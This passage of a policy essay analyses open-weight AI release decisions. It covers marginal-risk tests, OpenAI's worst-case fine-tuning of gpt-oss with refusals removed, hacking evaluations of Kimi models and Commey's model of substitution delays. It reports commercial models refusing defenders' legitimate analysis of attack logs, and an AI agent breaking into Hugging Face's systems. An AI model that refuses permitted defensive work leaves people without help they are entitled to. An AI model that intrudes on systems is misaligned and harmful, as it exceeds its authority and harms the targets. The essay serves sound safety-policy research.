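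K3 was therefore better than any earlier open model, though not hugely, and well behind the closed ones. Those facts would be a respectable defence of its release. A rule that allowed eight-point gains would have permitted K3, but it would also permit six more releases that each gained eight points, which would take the score to 80%.

Supporters of the test reply that if an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another one protects nobody and loses the benefits. This is correct for one developer making one decision, but it fails for developers as a group, because each can point to the others' models and none is responsible for the total increase in risk. One remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, instead of with last month's release. Another is to set an absolute limit on risk alongside the test, which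 is roughly what OpenAI did in 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused dangerous requests, but this is a poor measure of how safe the model is, because anyone can remove the refusals. OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, then measured the risk from the altered versions without releasing them.

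OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions behind this work. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, which sets an absolute limit. In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The second question concerns marginal risk, and is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

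Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version, with access to a web browser, on biology problems and another on hacking competitions.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. In OpenAI's own tests it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on every measure but one, where it was one point ahead. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Neither version of gpt-oss succeeded on simulated networks without hints, and nor did o3. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company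 released the model.

Other developers should copy the method, since it tests the model an attacker could end up with. The comparisons are less solid. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated the lead of gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 may instead understate the risk gpt-oss added. For biology, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version, and an attacker may get less than that.

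As a precaution, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had achieved little. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut. OpenAI was already treating one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

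### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to make its model less capable of finding and exploiting software flaws before publishing the weights. Its engineers had noticed that the model got steadily better at this during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

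Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%.

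This comparison is useful, and few developers publish one like it. It shows that the filtering achieved little. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3 had failed two thirds of the tasks, so the extra training added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. Someone could also try to restore the removed material through further training, a possibility that Wallace and colleagues raised about their own filtered model but did not test.

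Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by comparing it with existing models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push the absolute limit of hacking ability any further. Moonshot said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash also did better, with 85.7%. Moonshot added that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

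By these figures K3.1 Pro would easily pass a marginal risk test, but independent testing was less reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to trick or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42.

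The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Moonshot tested whether a model could break one program when given a hint, while AISI tested whether it could work its way through a whole network. A developer that defines the threat too narrowly in the first step of the added-risk test can get a reassuring result that doesn't cover the threat that matters.

The added risk also depends on what the release is compared with. K3.1 Pro offered nothing new compared with the most capable closed models. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 so that it can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Compared with what a criminal could already use without being monitored, the release probably added a good deal. This comparison fits the purpose of the test because it is based on what people could actually have used.

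### Three proposed rules

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered the year before. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act. This was sensible given how weak the evidence was. President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025, so the advice is now mainly of historical interest, though government testers still do some of the monitoring it called for.

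Monitoring prevents harm only if the results arrive in time and somebody can act on them. CAISI and AISI published their findings on K3 four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. AISI's findings on K3.1 Pro came out about a month after the weights did, by which time no one could withdraw them.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

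Tiers preserve more of the benefits than a ban would, but LLaMA's leak shows that vetted downloads are weak, because one careless or dishonest researcher can make the file public. The sandbox is safer for that reason, and closer to hosted access than to open weights. The proposal leaves government safety institutes and outside experts to work out the thresholds, and until they do, each developer sets its own. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no rule required anyone to check.

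In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for a firmer limit, under which developers would not publish the weights of models that could help people cause mass casualties. A fixed limit addresses the problem of risk growing in small steps, because it rules out any model that crosses it, however little risk that model adds to the previous one. One drawback is that someone has to measure whether a model has crossed the limit, and most of the available tests use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Another is that the limit blocks a model even when an equally dangerous one is already free to download, which gives up the benefits of release for very little safety.

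Each rule would have treated K3.1 Pro differently. NTIA's approach would have allowed the release, with AISI's result then counting as a reason to reconsider. A tiered system with a strict threshold for hacking would probably have limited the weights to vetted researchers. A limit based on mass casualties might not have applied unless the assessors counted attacks on hospitals and power grids, since most hacking causes financial losses rather than deaths.

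## Whom a delay holds back

Even a strict rule against publishing K3.1 Pro would probably not have kept its level of hacking ability from criminals permanently. Another developer would eventually have published an equally strong model, or somebody would have copied a closed one. Most arguments for withholding a model are therefore arguments for delay, and a delay is useful only if it holds back people who would do harm for longer than it holds back people who would prevent it. That depends on who can get a substitute (another model or tool that does the job well enough) and how soon.

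### Attackers, defenders and published research

After the argument over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth, so their answer alone can't settle whether to publish.

Publication helps an attacker who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have it. The most capable attackers may discover it themselves, and the least capable can't use it. The people in between gain most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call their position the "Goldilocks zone". Who is in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea helps experts who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could have written it from the paper. Weights help people who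 could not afford to train the model.

Defenders need more to go right. They have to learn something they didn't know, a remedy has to exist, somebody has to find it, and it has to reach everyone at risk. Defenders usually manage this with software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet.

In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, though people in computer security routinely publish such findings.

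Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI resembled the lock problem, because they exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can hardly stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant share of AI cases, more often than in computer security.

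With hacking models, the argument returns to software, where defenders are better placed, but patches no longer protect as well as they did in 2020. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the fixes revealed flaws that users' browsers still had.

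### Four policies and three kinds of actor

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the question about substitutes into a mathematical model. A developer has finished training an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies:

- keep the system on hosted access;
- open a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have it before the developer publishes the weights;
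- publish the weights immediately, with safeguards;
- publish the weights immediately, with as few restrictions as possible.

The choice affects three kinds of actor. Capable adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can steal the weights, distil the hosted system, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Scattered defenders, such as a small utility or a volunteer who maintains free software, may have none of these options. Casual misusers would do harm only if it were easy, and Commey treats them as having no substitute.

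If the developer withholds the system, adversaries and defenders wait for substitutes that arrive at random, at a rate of λ_S a year for adversaries and λ_D for defenders. Commey uses baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which are illustrative and not measured. At a rate of 0.95, adversaries who still have no substitute have about a 1.8% chance of getting one in any given week. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years.

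With a constant rate λ, the chance that a group still has nothing after t years is exp(−λt), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance that it has a substitute is 1 − exp(−λt). Subtracting the defenders' chance from the adversaries' gives the adversaries' advantage under restriction:

[1 − exp(−λ_S t)] − [1 − exp(−λ_D t)] = exp(−λ_D t) − exp(−λ_S t)

This is above zero exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D, however long the restriction has lasted. At the baseline rates, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Commey uses the term "access inversion" for this pattern, in which a restriction meant to give defenders a head start gives adversaries one instead.

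### What a release adds to each group

Suppose the system adds an amount q to what a group can do. If the developer publishes the weights, every group gains q immediately. If it doesn't, a group's expected gain after t years is q × [1 − exp(−λt)]. The release therefore adds q × exp(−λt), which is q multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack the system.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 3 years |
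|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.79q | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Scattered defenders | 1.43 years | 0.84q | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Casual misusers | No substitute | Nearly q | Nearly q | Nearly q |

A release therefore helps casual misusers most, and it helps defenders more than capable adversaries. Defenders' advantage over capable adversaries seems to favor openness, but restrictions work best against casual misusers. Commey assumes that hosted access stops 96% of the harm casual misusers would otherwise do.

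The comparison between adversaries and defenders also assumes that the system is equally useful to both. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the system. After a year, the release has added slightly more to the adversaries (0.68) than to the defenders (0.61). In another, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, and the release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

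Commey then asks when publishing the weights is better overall than hosted access. Faster adversaries always shift the balance towards release, because more of the harm they would do happens anyway. To find the tipping point, imagine first that adversaries would never get a substitute and that hosted access is the better policy. Divide its lead over release by all the harm adversaries would do if they had the system from the start, with later years counting for less, and call the result θ. In a simple version where harm is proportional to capability, release becomes the better policy once λ_S exceeds

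0.35 × θ / (1 − θ)

where 0.35 is Commey's yearly discount rate. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, an average wait of almost three years. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, and adversaries would have to find a substitute within about nine months on average. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and hosted access is better even when adversaries already have an equivalent system. That can happen when casual misuse is very harmful, or when publishing the weights risks a severe loss that nobody can reverse.

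### When a head start is real

A defender-first window lets the developer give some defenders the system while keeping it from casual misusers. It works only if those defenders put protections in place before the window closes and before adversaries find a substitute.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, and τ the length of the window in years. Two things can happen first, a deployment or a substitute, and together they arrive at a rate of μ + λ_S. The chance that at least one of them happens during the window is 1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ). The chance that the deployment came first is μ / (μ + λ_S). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a real head start:

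[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

Commey reaches the same formula by calculus. If the window is three months and defenders need three months on average, μ is 4. With λ_S at 0.95, the chance is [4/4.95] × [1 − exp(−4.95 × 0.25)], or about 57%. Without any adversaries it would still be only 63%, because many defenders would not finish in time, so in a window this short slow deployment lowers the chance more than adversaries do. At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5, defenders need nearly five months on average, and the chance falls to 42% with λ_S unchanged.

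A longer window helps only up to a point. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and an unlimited window would barely raise that chance.

The formula also leaves out how many people the selected defenders protect. In Commey's baseline, they have about half the defensive reach of an open release, and a badly chosen group could have much less. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to results, such as tested patches and the share of widely used free software that those patches cover. This would provide the agreed end point that Mythos Preview's restricted period lacked. Without records of what defenders deployed, outsiders can't tell whether their early access protected anyone.

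### Why fast adversaries don't settle the matter

Commey's own results show that access inversion is not enough to justify immediate release. At the baseline rates, where adversaries are faster than defenders, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scored −1.067 on an arbitrary welfare scale, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards (−1.112). Hosted access scored −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

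Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access came first 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

The amount of casual misuse affected the results more than the speed of adversaries did. Hosted access was best in 25.3% of cases when adversaries were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest, but that share rose from 2.5% with the least casual misuse to 38.2% with the most. Anyone who argues for release on the grounds that states will get the technology anyway still has to estimate how much everyone else would misuse it.

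Some of Commey's assumptions favour openness. In the baseline, open weights bring four to five times as much everyday benefit as hosted access, excluding any effect on security, and Commey found that these benefits affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution. Commey also assumes that defenders can use published weights from the first day, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. When Commey added delays of up to nine months between publication and use, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the system working before adversaries did.

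Other assumptions could mislead in either direction. One is that the two groups find substitutes independently, whereas in reality a new open model reaches both on the same day. Another is that nothing defenders do helps attackers, which the Firefox test contradicts. A third is that a group that has waited a year is no more likely to get a substitute next week than one that has just started waiting. That may be roughly right for a theft, but rivals need time to build a comparable model. At the baseline rate, adversaries have a 21% chance of getting a substitute in the first three months, which seems high if they have to wait for someone to train one.

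### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D. The closest thing to a measurement is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that performs as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months for hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

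The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill and attempted five times. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models, since it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

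The open models were much cheaper to run. A long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

AISI warned in July that open models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring, and for a short time they didn't. In the joint test of Kimi K3 that month, CAISI reported that K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. An open model can be a few months behind on average scores and further behind on the most dangerous step.

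K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 about five months after that model's release, and AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held. On the easiest of the three new networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin. By then, two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the attack on the hardest network, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to do. Martin also reports a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open models will probably match the current best closed models in 2027.

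Other estimates are similar but vary with the test. Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months in December 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that material from public tests gets into training data, so the private figure may be the better guide to real use.

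### From a lag to a waiting time

If adversaries' average wait were five and a half months, the middle of AISI's July range, λ_S would be about 2.2 a year, and the chance of a real head start in the three-month example would fall from 57% to 51%. But if open models reliably arrived at least four months after closed ones, and adversaries had no other source, a three-month window would close before they had access. The chance would then be the full 63%, or 74% with a four-month window. A predictable lag therefore makes a short defender-first window more valuable than Commey's formula implies.

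Commey argues against using the measured lag to estimate either rate. A state that has stolen the weights doesn't wait for an open model, so its λ_S could be much higher than the lag implies. A small utility may wait longer than the lag, because it needs hardware and staff as well as the model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. These models are a better guide to when people with few resources get a substitute. Casual misusers can get them too, so Commey's assumption that this group never finds a substitute is too strong.

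Defenders can also have access to a hosted model and still be unable to use it. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security staff wanted to use AI to analyze records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so for a while the attacker had fewer restrictions than the people investigating the attack. This is one incident, and Commey points out that it does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

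Researchers also disagree about which substitutes should count. Commey's rates include models that rival developers publish. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude these on principle. They argue that a researcher who says that someone else will publish anyway should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Commey's approach, like the marginal risk test, is better suited to one developer's decision than to a norm meant to bind everyone, because it counts the releases that the norm would prevent as evidence that the norm is useless.

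A reviewer could estimate the rates twice, with and without rivals' open models. Removing those models would make little difference to a state that can train or steal one, but a large difference to people who depend on free downloads, including volunteers who fix software, petty criminals and that state's citizens.

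## The argument that the debate neglects people under autocracies

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers published a short opinion article in The Hill, *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing*. They argued that the technology would probably do the most harm in authoritarian states, which the debate about releasing it had "largely missed". People who thought about autocrats mostly worried about Chinese and Russian propaganda in the United States rather than about the citizens of autocracies. Drexel and Withers both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Drexel had studied Chinese authoritarian technologies at Tsinghua University.

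### The argument step by step

Drexel and Withers did not number their premises, but the argument has four factual steps and a conclusion:

1. Generative AI makes propaganda cheaper and better, because it produces original and convincing material in bulk. (Empirical)
2. Autocracies direct far more propaganda at their own people than at foreigners. (Empirical)
3. Those people have fewer defences. Democracies have many technologists working against online manipulation, while an autocrat can use the whole state to make manipulation work better. (Empirical)
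4. Companies in the United States and allied countries lead in generative AI, so it matters what they publish, sell or fail to secure. (Empirical, and a description of early 2023)
5. Companies should therefore tighten their security and stop open-sourcing the technical details of their leading models. The US government should restrict exports of such models, give research funding only to recipients with strong security, and pay with its allies for counter-propaganda at home and inside autocracies. (A recommendation, which also needs judgements of value)

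The main value judgement is that an American company or government should count harm to a Chinese or Russian citizen when it decides what to release. Few people would reject that outright, though they may disagree about how much weight such harm deserves. The recommendation also assumes that preventing this harm is worth losing the benefits of openness, some of which would go to people in autocracies. Drexel and Withers say little about those benefits. They call the release of Meta's OPT-175B and of BLOOM well-intentioned but "a boon to propagandists". They also appeal to self-interest, predicting that better propaganda in China and Russia would lead to more international catastrophes.

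The article offers little evidence for its factual premises, as one would expect at that length. It reports that in 2019 Xi Jinping ordered the Chinese party-state to use AI to "comprehensively increase" its ability to shape public opinion. Its Russian example is a fake video in which Ukraine's president called on Ukrainians to surrender. The video targeted foreigners, so it illustrates the threat that Drexel and Withers thought was already getting too much attention.

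Even if the factual premises are true, more propaganda does not necessarily cause more harm. A government that already controls the television news and pays people to write posts may gain little from another million posts. But AI could save such a government a larger share of its costs than it saved the office in the earlier example, which was trying to sway foreign voters. AI did three quarters of that office's writing but saved only 15% of its budget, because writing was a small part of the cost. A state that owns the platforms might spend almost nothing on distribution, in which case the same help would cut its costs by three quarters. However, Drexel and Withers put Chinese and Russian spending on propaganda agencies at billions of dollars a year, so a lack of money may not be what limits these states. The additional harm therefore depends largely on whether AI makes propaganda more persuasive,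 not just cheaper.

The conclusion also requires that withholding a model would make a difference. Drexel and Withers admit that keeping models from autocrats is "a tall order", since a finished model is easy to steal and copy. They hope to gain time for open societies to understand, detect and reduce the harms. This is the reasoning behind a defender-first window, but it works badly for people under autocracies, because an American laboratory that invents a better detector of machine-written propaganda cannot install it on a platform that takes orders from the Chinese government. The delay would mostly protect people in democracies. Only the proposal for counter-propaganda inside autocracies would use the extra time to help the people the article is about.

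### What the main release documents cover

The charge of neglect is also a factual claim, and readers can check it against what people wrote about release before and after the article. Three works are relevant besides those on GPT-2, the levels of release and marginal risk. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown University, examines how propagandists could use text generators. It came out a month before the article. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which came out a month after the article, discusses when it is right to restrict what AI systems can do or who can use them. The third is *Geopolitical Considerations*, the chapter on foreign countries in NTIA's 2024 report on open weights.

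| Work | Role of states | Harm to a state's own population |
|---|---|---|
| *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) | Skilled attackers who are hard to monitor | Not discussed |
| Goldstein and colleagues (2023) | Sponsors of covert campaigns, foreign and domestic | Covert propaganda included, other digital repression set aside |
| Solaiman (2023) | Regulators and funders of research | Not discussed |
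| Anderljung and Hazell (2023) | Misusers of AI, including at home | A paragraph on surveillance, but no case study |
| Kapoor and colleagues (2024) | Sponsors of hacking and propaganda | Not among the seven kinds of misuse |
| NTIA (2024) | Military, intelligence and economic rivals | Not discussed; human rights count as a benefit of US models |

The charge holds for most of these works. OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorts malicious users into three tiers: curious amateurs, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored actors. OpenAI thought the top tier was the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. But it explained that it couldn't spare significant resources to fight such groups, and that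 governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so. This division of labour is sensible when a foreign government misuses the model, but it doesn't help people whose own government does.

To imitate Marxist-Leninist extremists, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts that included Mao Zedong's Little Red Book and Muammar Gaddafi's Green Book, which the two rulers had pressed on their own populations. The researchers used such works because recent ones by people outside government were rare. Although the texts were suited to studying state propaganda, the researchers treated the output as a sample of what extremists and terrorists might produce.

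OpenAI had a reason to leave states out of its decision. It expected staged release to affect mainly low- and middle-tier attackers, and a developer who believes that holding back a model won't stop governments has little reason to plan around them. Some of the silence about repression may therefore come from doubt that release norms can stop governments. But OpenAI considered states as attackers in general and did not ask what they might do to their own citizens.

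Kapoor and colleagues compiled their list of seven misuses by surveying what others had written about open models. The list ranges from pandemic viruses to scams with cloned voices but omits state repression, which suggests that the subject was still marginal a year after the article. Solaiman worries about power concentrated in rich companies, and comes closest to the subject in a remark on the drawbacks of cutting off a region at war.

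NTIA's chapter is a clear case of neglecting people under autocracies because foreign states are its whole subject. NTIA warned that "countries of concern", its term for rival states, could build on American open models and spend the money they saved on other things. They would get good models without the chips the United States was trying to deny them, and could use those models for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms without American developers knowing. NTIA conceded that nobody knew how much open models would add to what these countries could do anyway.

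The chapter mentions that a rival could build a model for disinformation but doesn't say who would receive the disinformation. Human rights come up only among the benefits. NTIA hoped that if other countries adopted American open models, the United States would have more influence over global norms and could promote tools that respect human rights, but added that this was "not a given". A model that made censorship cheaper without strengthening a rival's army, intelligence services or economy would hardly count as a risk in this assessment. The chapter also divides the world into rivals and partners, and doesn't discuss partners that repress their own citizens.

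### Where the charge is too strong

Goldstein and colleagues did discuss domestic propaganda. They defined an influence operation as any covert or deceptive effort to influence an audience's opinions, whoever ran it. One of their examples is a campaign that supported Tanzania's government and used false copyright complaints against activists' accounts. Twitter removed it in 2021. They noted that many commentators thought domestic operations more worrying than foreign ones, and that much recent research and public attention went to foreign campaigns. This was part of the complaint that Drexel and Withers made in their article a month later.

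Goldstein and colleagues' definition still leaves out much of what an autocracy does. State television broadcasts its evening news openly, so the news falls largely outside a study of covert operations. They also explicitly excluded censorship and other forms of digital repression.

Because of that focus, the reasons people gave in 2023 support the first premise somewhat less well for propaganda at home than for propaganda abroad. They expected AI to help propagandists who don't know their audience's language or culture, and to hide campaigns that investigators now catch by spotting copied text. A government addressing its own people already knows the language and often has no need to hide. Other expected gains would apply at home too, such as messages tailored to each reader and chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

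Anderljung and Hazell are the clearest counterexample. They wrote that authoritarian governments could use AI to make domestic surveillance more effective, and described how China had used such technology in persecuting the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. They also relayed an existing proposal that democracies respond by coordinating export controls. So people who wrote about restricting AI knew of the subject, although the technologies Anderljung and Hazell named were face and voice recognition and predictive policing, not text generators. The three cases they worked through in detail were toxin design, harmful images and spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one victim.

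By 2026 the debate had changed somewhat. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) argued that machine learning had become "the operating system of contemporary surveillance and information control". Several of them were AI researchers, though their subject was authoritarian use of AI rather than the timing of releases. Bengio and colleagues devote eight chapters to particular risks, including one on influence and manipulation and another on human autonomy. No chapter title mentions state repression, but this is only weak evidence of neglect, since either of those two chapters could cover it.

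### Applying a misuse framework to a state

Anderljung and Hazell also offer a way to test Drexel and Withers's conclusion. They describe misuse as a chain in which somebody obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces a response, such as prosecution. They generally prefer to act late in the chain, because a court or a platform can see what a person did, while restricting a tool also hurts people who meant no harm. They favour restricting the tool when later measures are inadequate, the harm is large and the restriction can be targeted.

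The later measures are usually inadequate in an autocracy. Goldstein and colleagues list measures such as cooperation between platforms and AI companies to identify machine-written posts, proof that a real person is behind each account, and media literacy campaigns. All of these need institutions that the propagandist doesn't control. If the government can give orders to the platforms, the courts and the schools, outsiders can do little except try to keep it from getting the model. This is probably the best argument for restricting release, and Drexel and Withers only hint at it.

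Whether a restriction can be targeted is harder to answer. Anderljung and Hazell propose comparing the harm that a measure prevents with the benefit it destroys. In plain words, their formula is

(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse affected ÷ share of legitimate use affected) × (average effect on misuse ÷ average effect on legitimate use)

If the result is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits.

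Suppose a developer decides not to publish a model's weights. This decision affects every user, good or bad, so the middle fraction is 1. Suppose also that the propaganda ministry finds a decent substitute and does only 10% less harm, while researchers and small companies lose half their benefit. The last fraction is then 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, and the harm would have to be more than five times the benefit to justify the decision.

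Now suppose the model is already offered through hosted access, and the developer closes the accounts of government propaganda offices. If this blocks 60% of the misuse and 2% of legitimate use, the middle fraction is 30. With the same last fraction, the measure is worthwhile if the harm is more than a sixth of the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might readily refuse service to a censor and still hesitate to withhold its weights from everyone. But refusing service only works while the weights stay private.

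### Why the gap might have arisen

Nobody has established why writers on release norms paid so little attention to repression. One possible explanation is that developers respond to critics who can cause them trouble. Anderljung and Hazell recount that the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo called for an investigation into misuse of Stable Diffusion in September 2022, a month after its release. Her concerns included propaganda, violent imagery, pornography and copyright. People in Belarus have no representative in Congress to call for an investigation on their behalf.

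The usual picture of misuse may also help explain the neglect. Kapoor and colleagues took their six steps from computer security, where the attacker is typically an outsider and the law is on the defender's side. In studies of propaganda, the outsider is often a foreign power. This part of the explanation has support in Goldstein and colleagues, who write that research on online influence operations grew dramatically after Russia interfered in the 2016 US election. This outlook was still common after Drexel and Withers's article. Brookings' *Propaganda, foreign interference, and generative AI*, testimony for a US Senate forum in November 2023, presented autocrats' use of the technology as part of a contest between democracies and "their authoritarian challengers".

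Researchers also study what they can get data on. Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred influence operations after 2016 and gave researchers material from them. A platform that works for the government has no reason to remove the government's posts, let alone give them to a university abroad. The missing data would make domestic propaganda look rarer than it is, though this point does not appear in the works on release.

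Finally, the people affected were mostly absent from the debate. Solaiman wrote that those whom AI systems harm most are rarely found in large technology companies, and Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that they did not represent many of the communities that AI propaganda might reach. Neither was writing specifically about autocracies, but the point is easily extended to them, since a citizen who criticises the government at a foreign workshop may be punished at home.

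### Safety from the state

In December 2025, Bethany Allen, Nathan Attrill and Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, made a broader version of the complaint in an article for The Strategist, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*. They wrote that technology companies use "AI safety" for systems that reflect human values and protect people's well-being, so a chatbot that encourages self-harm counts as unsafe. They wanted the term to also cover protection from abuse by governments.

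The word "safety" can also work against that aim. According to The Strategist, the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human well-being. An international agreement to make AI "safe" could therefore commit one government to protecting its critics while allowing another to silence them. Adding state abuse to the definition would at least expose the disagreement.

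Allen, Attrill and Ryan share Drexel and Withers's concern but differ from them on nearly everything else. They write about censorship, policing, courts and prisons as well as propaganda. They worry mainly about Chinese models, and a Western company cannot keep those from the Chinese state by withholding its own. They also fear that companies in democracies could develop similar tools if governments leave the matter to the market.

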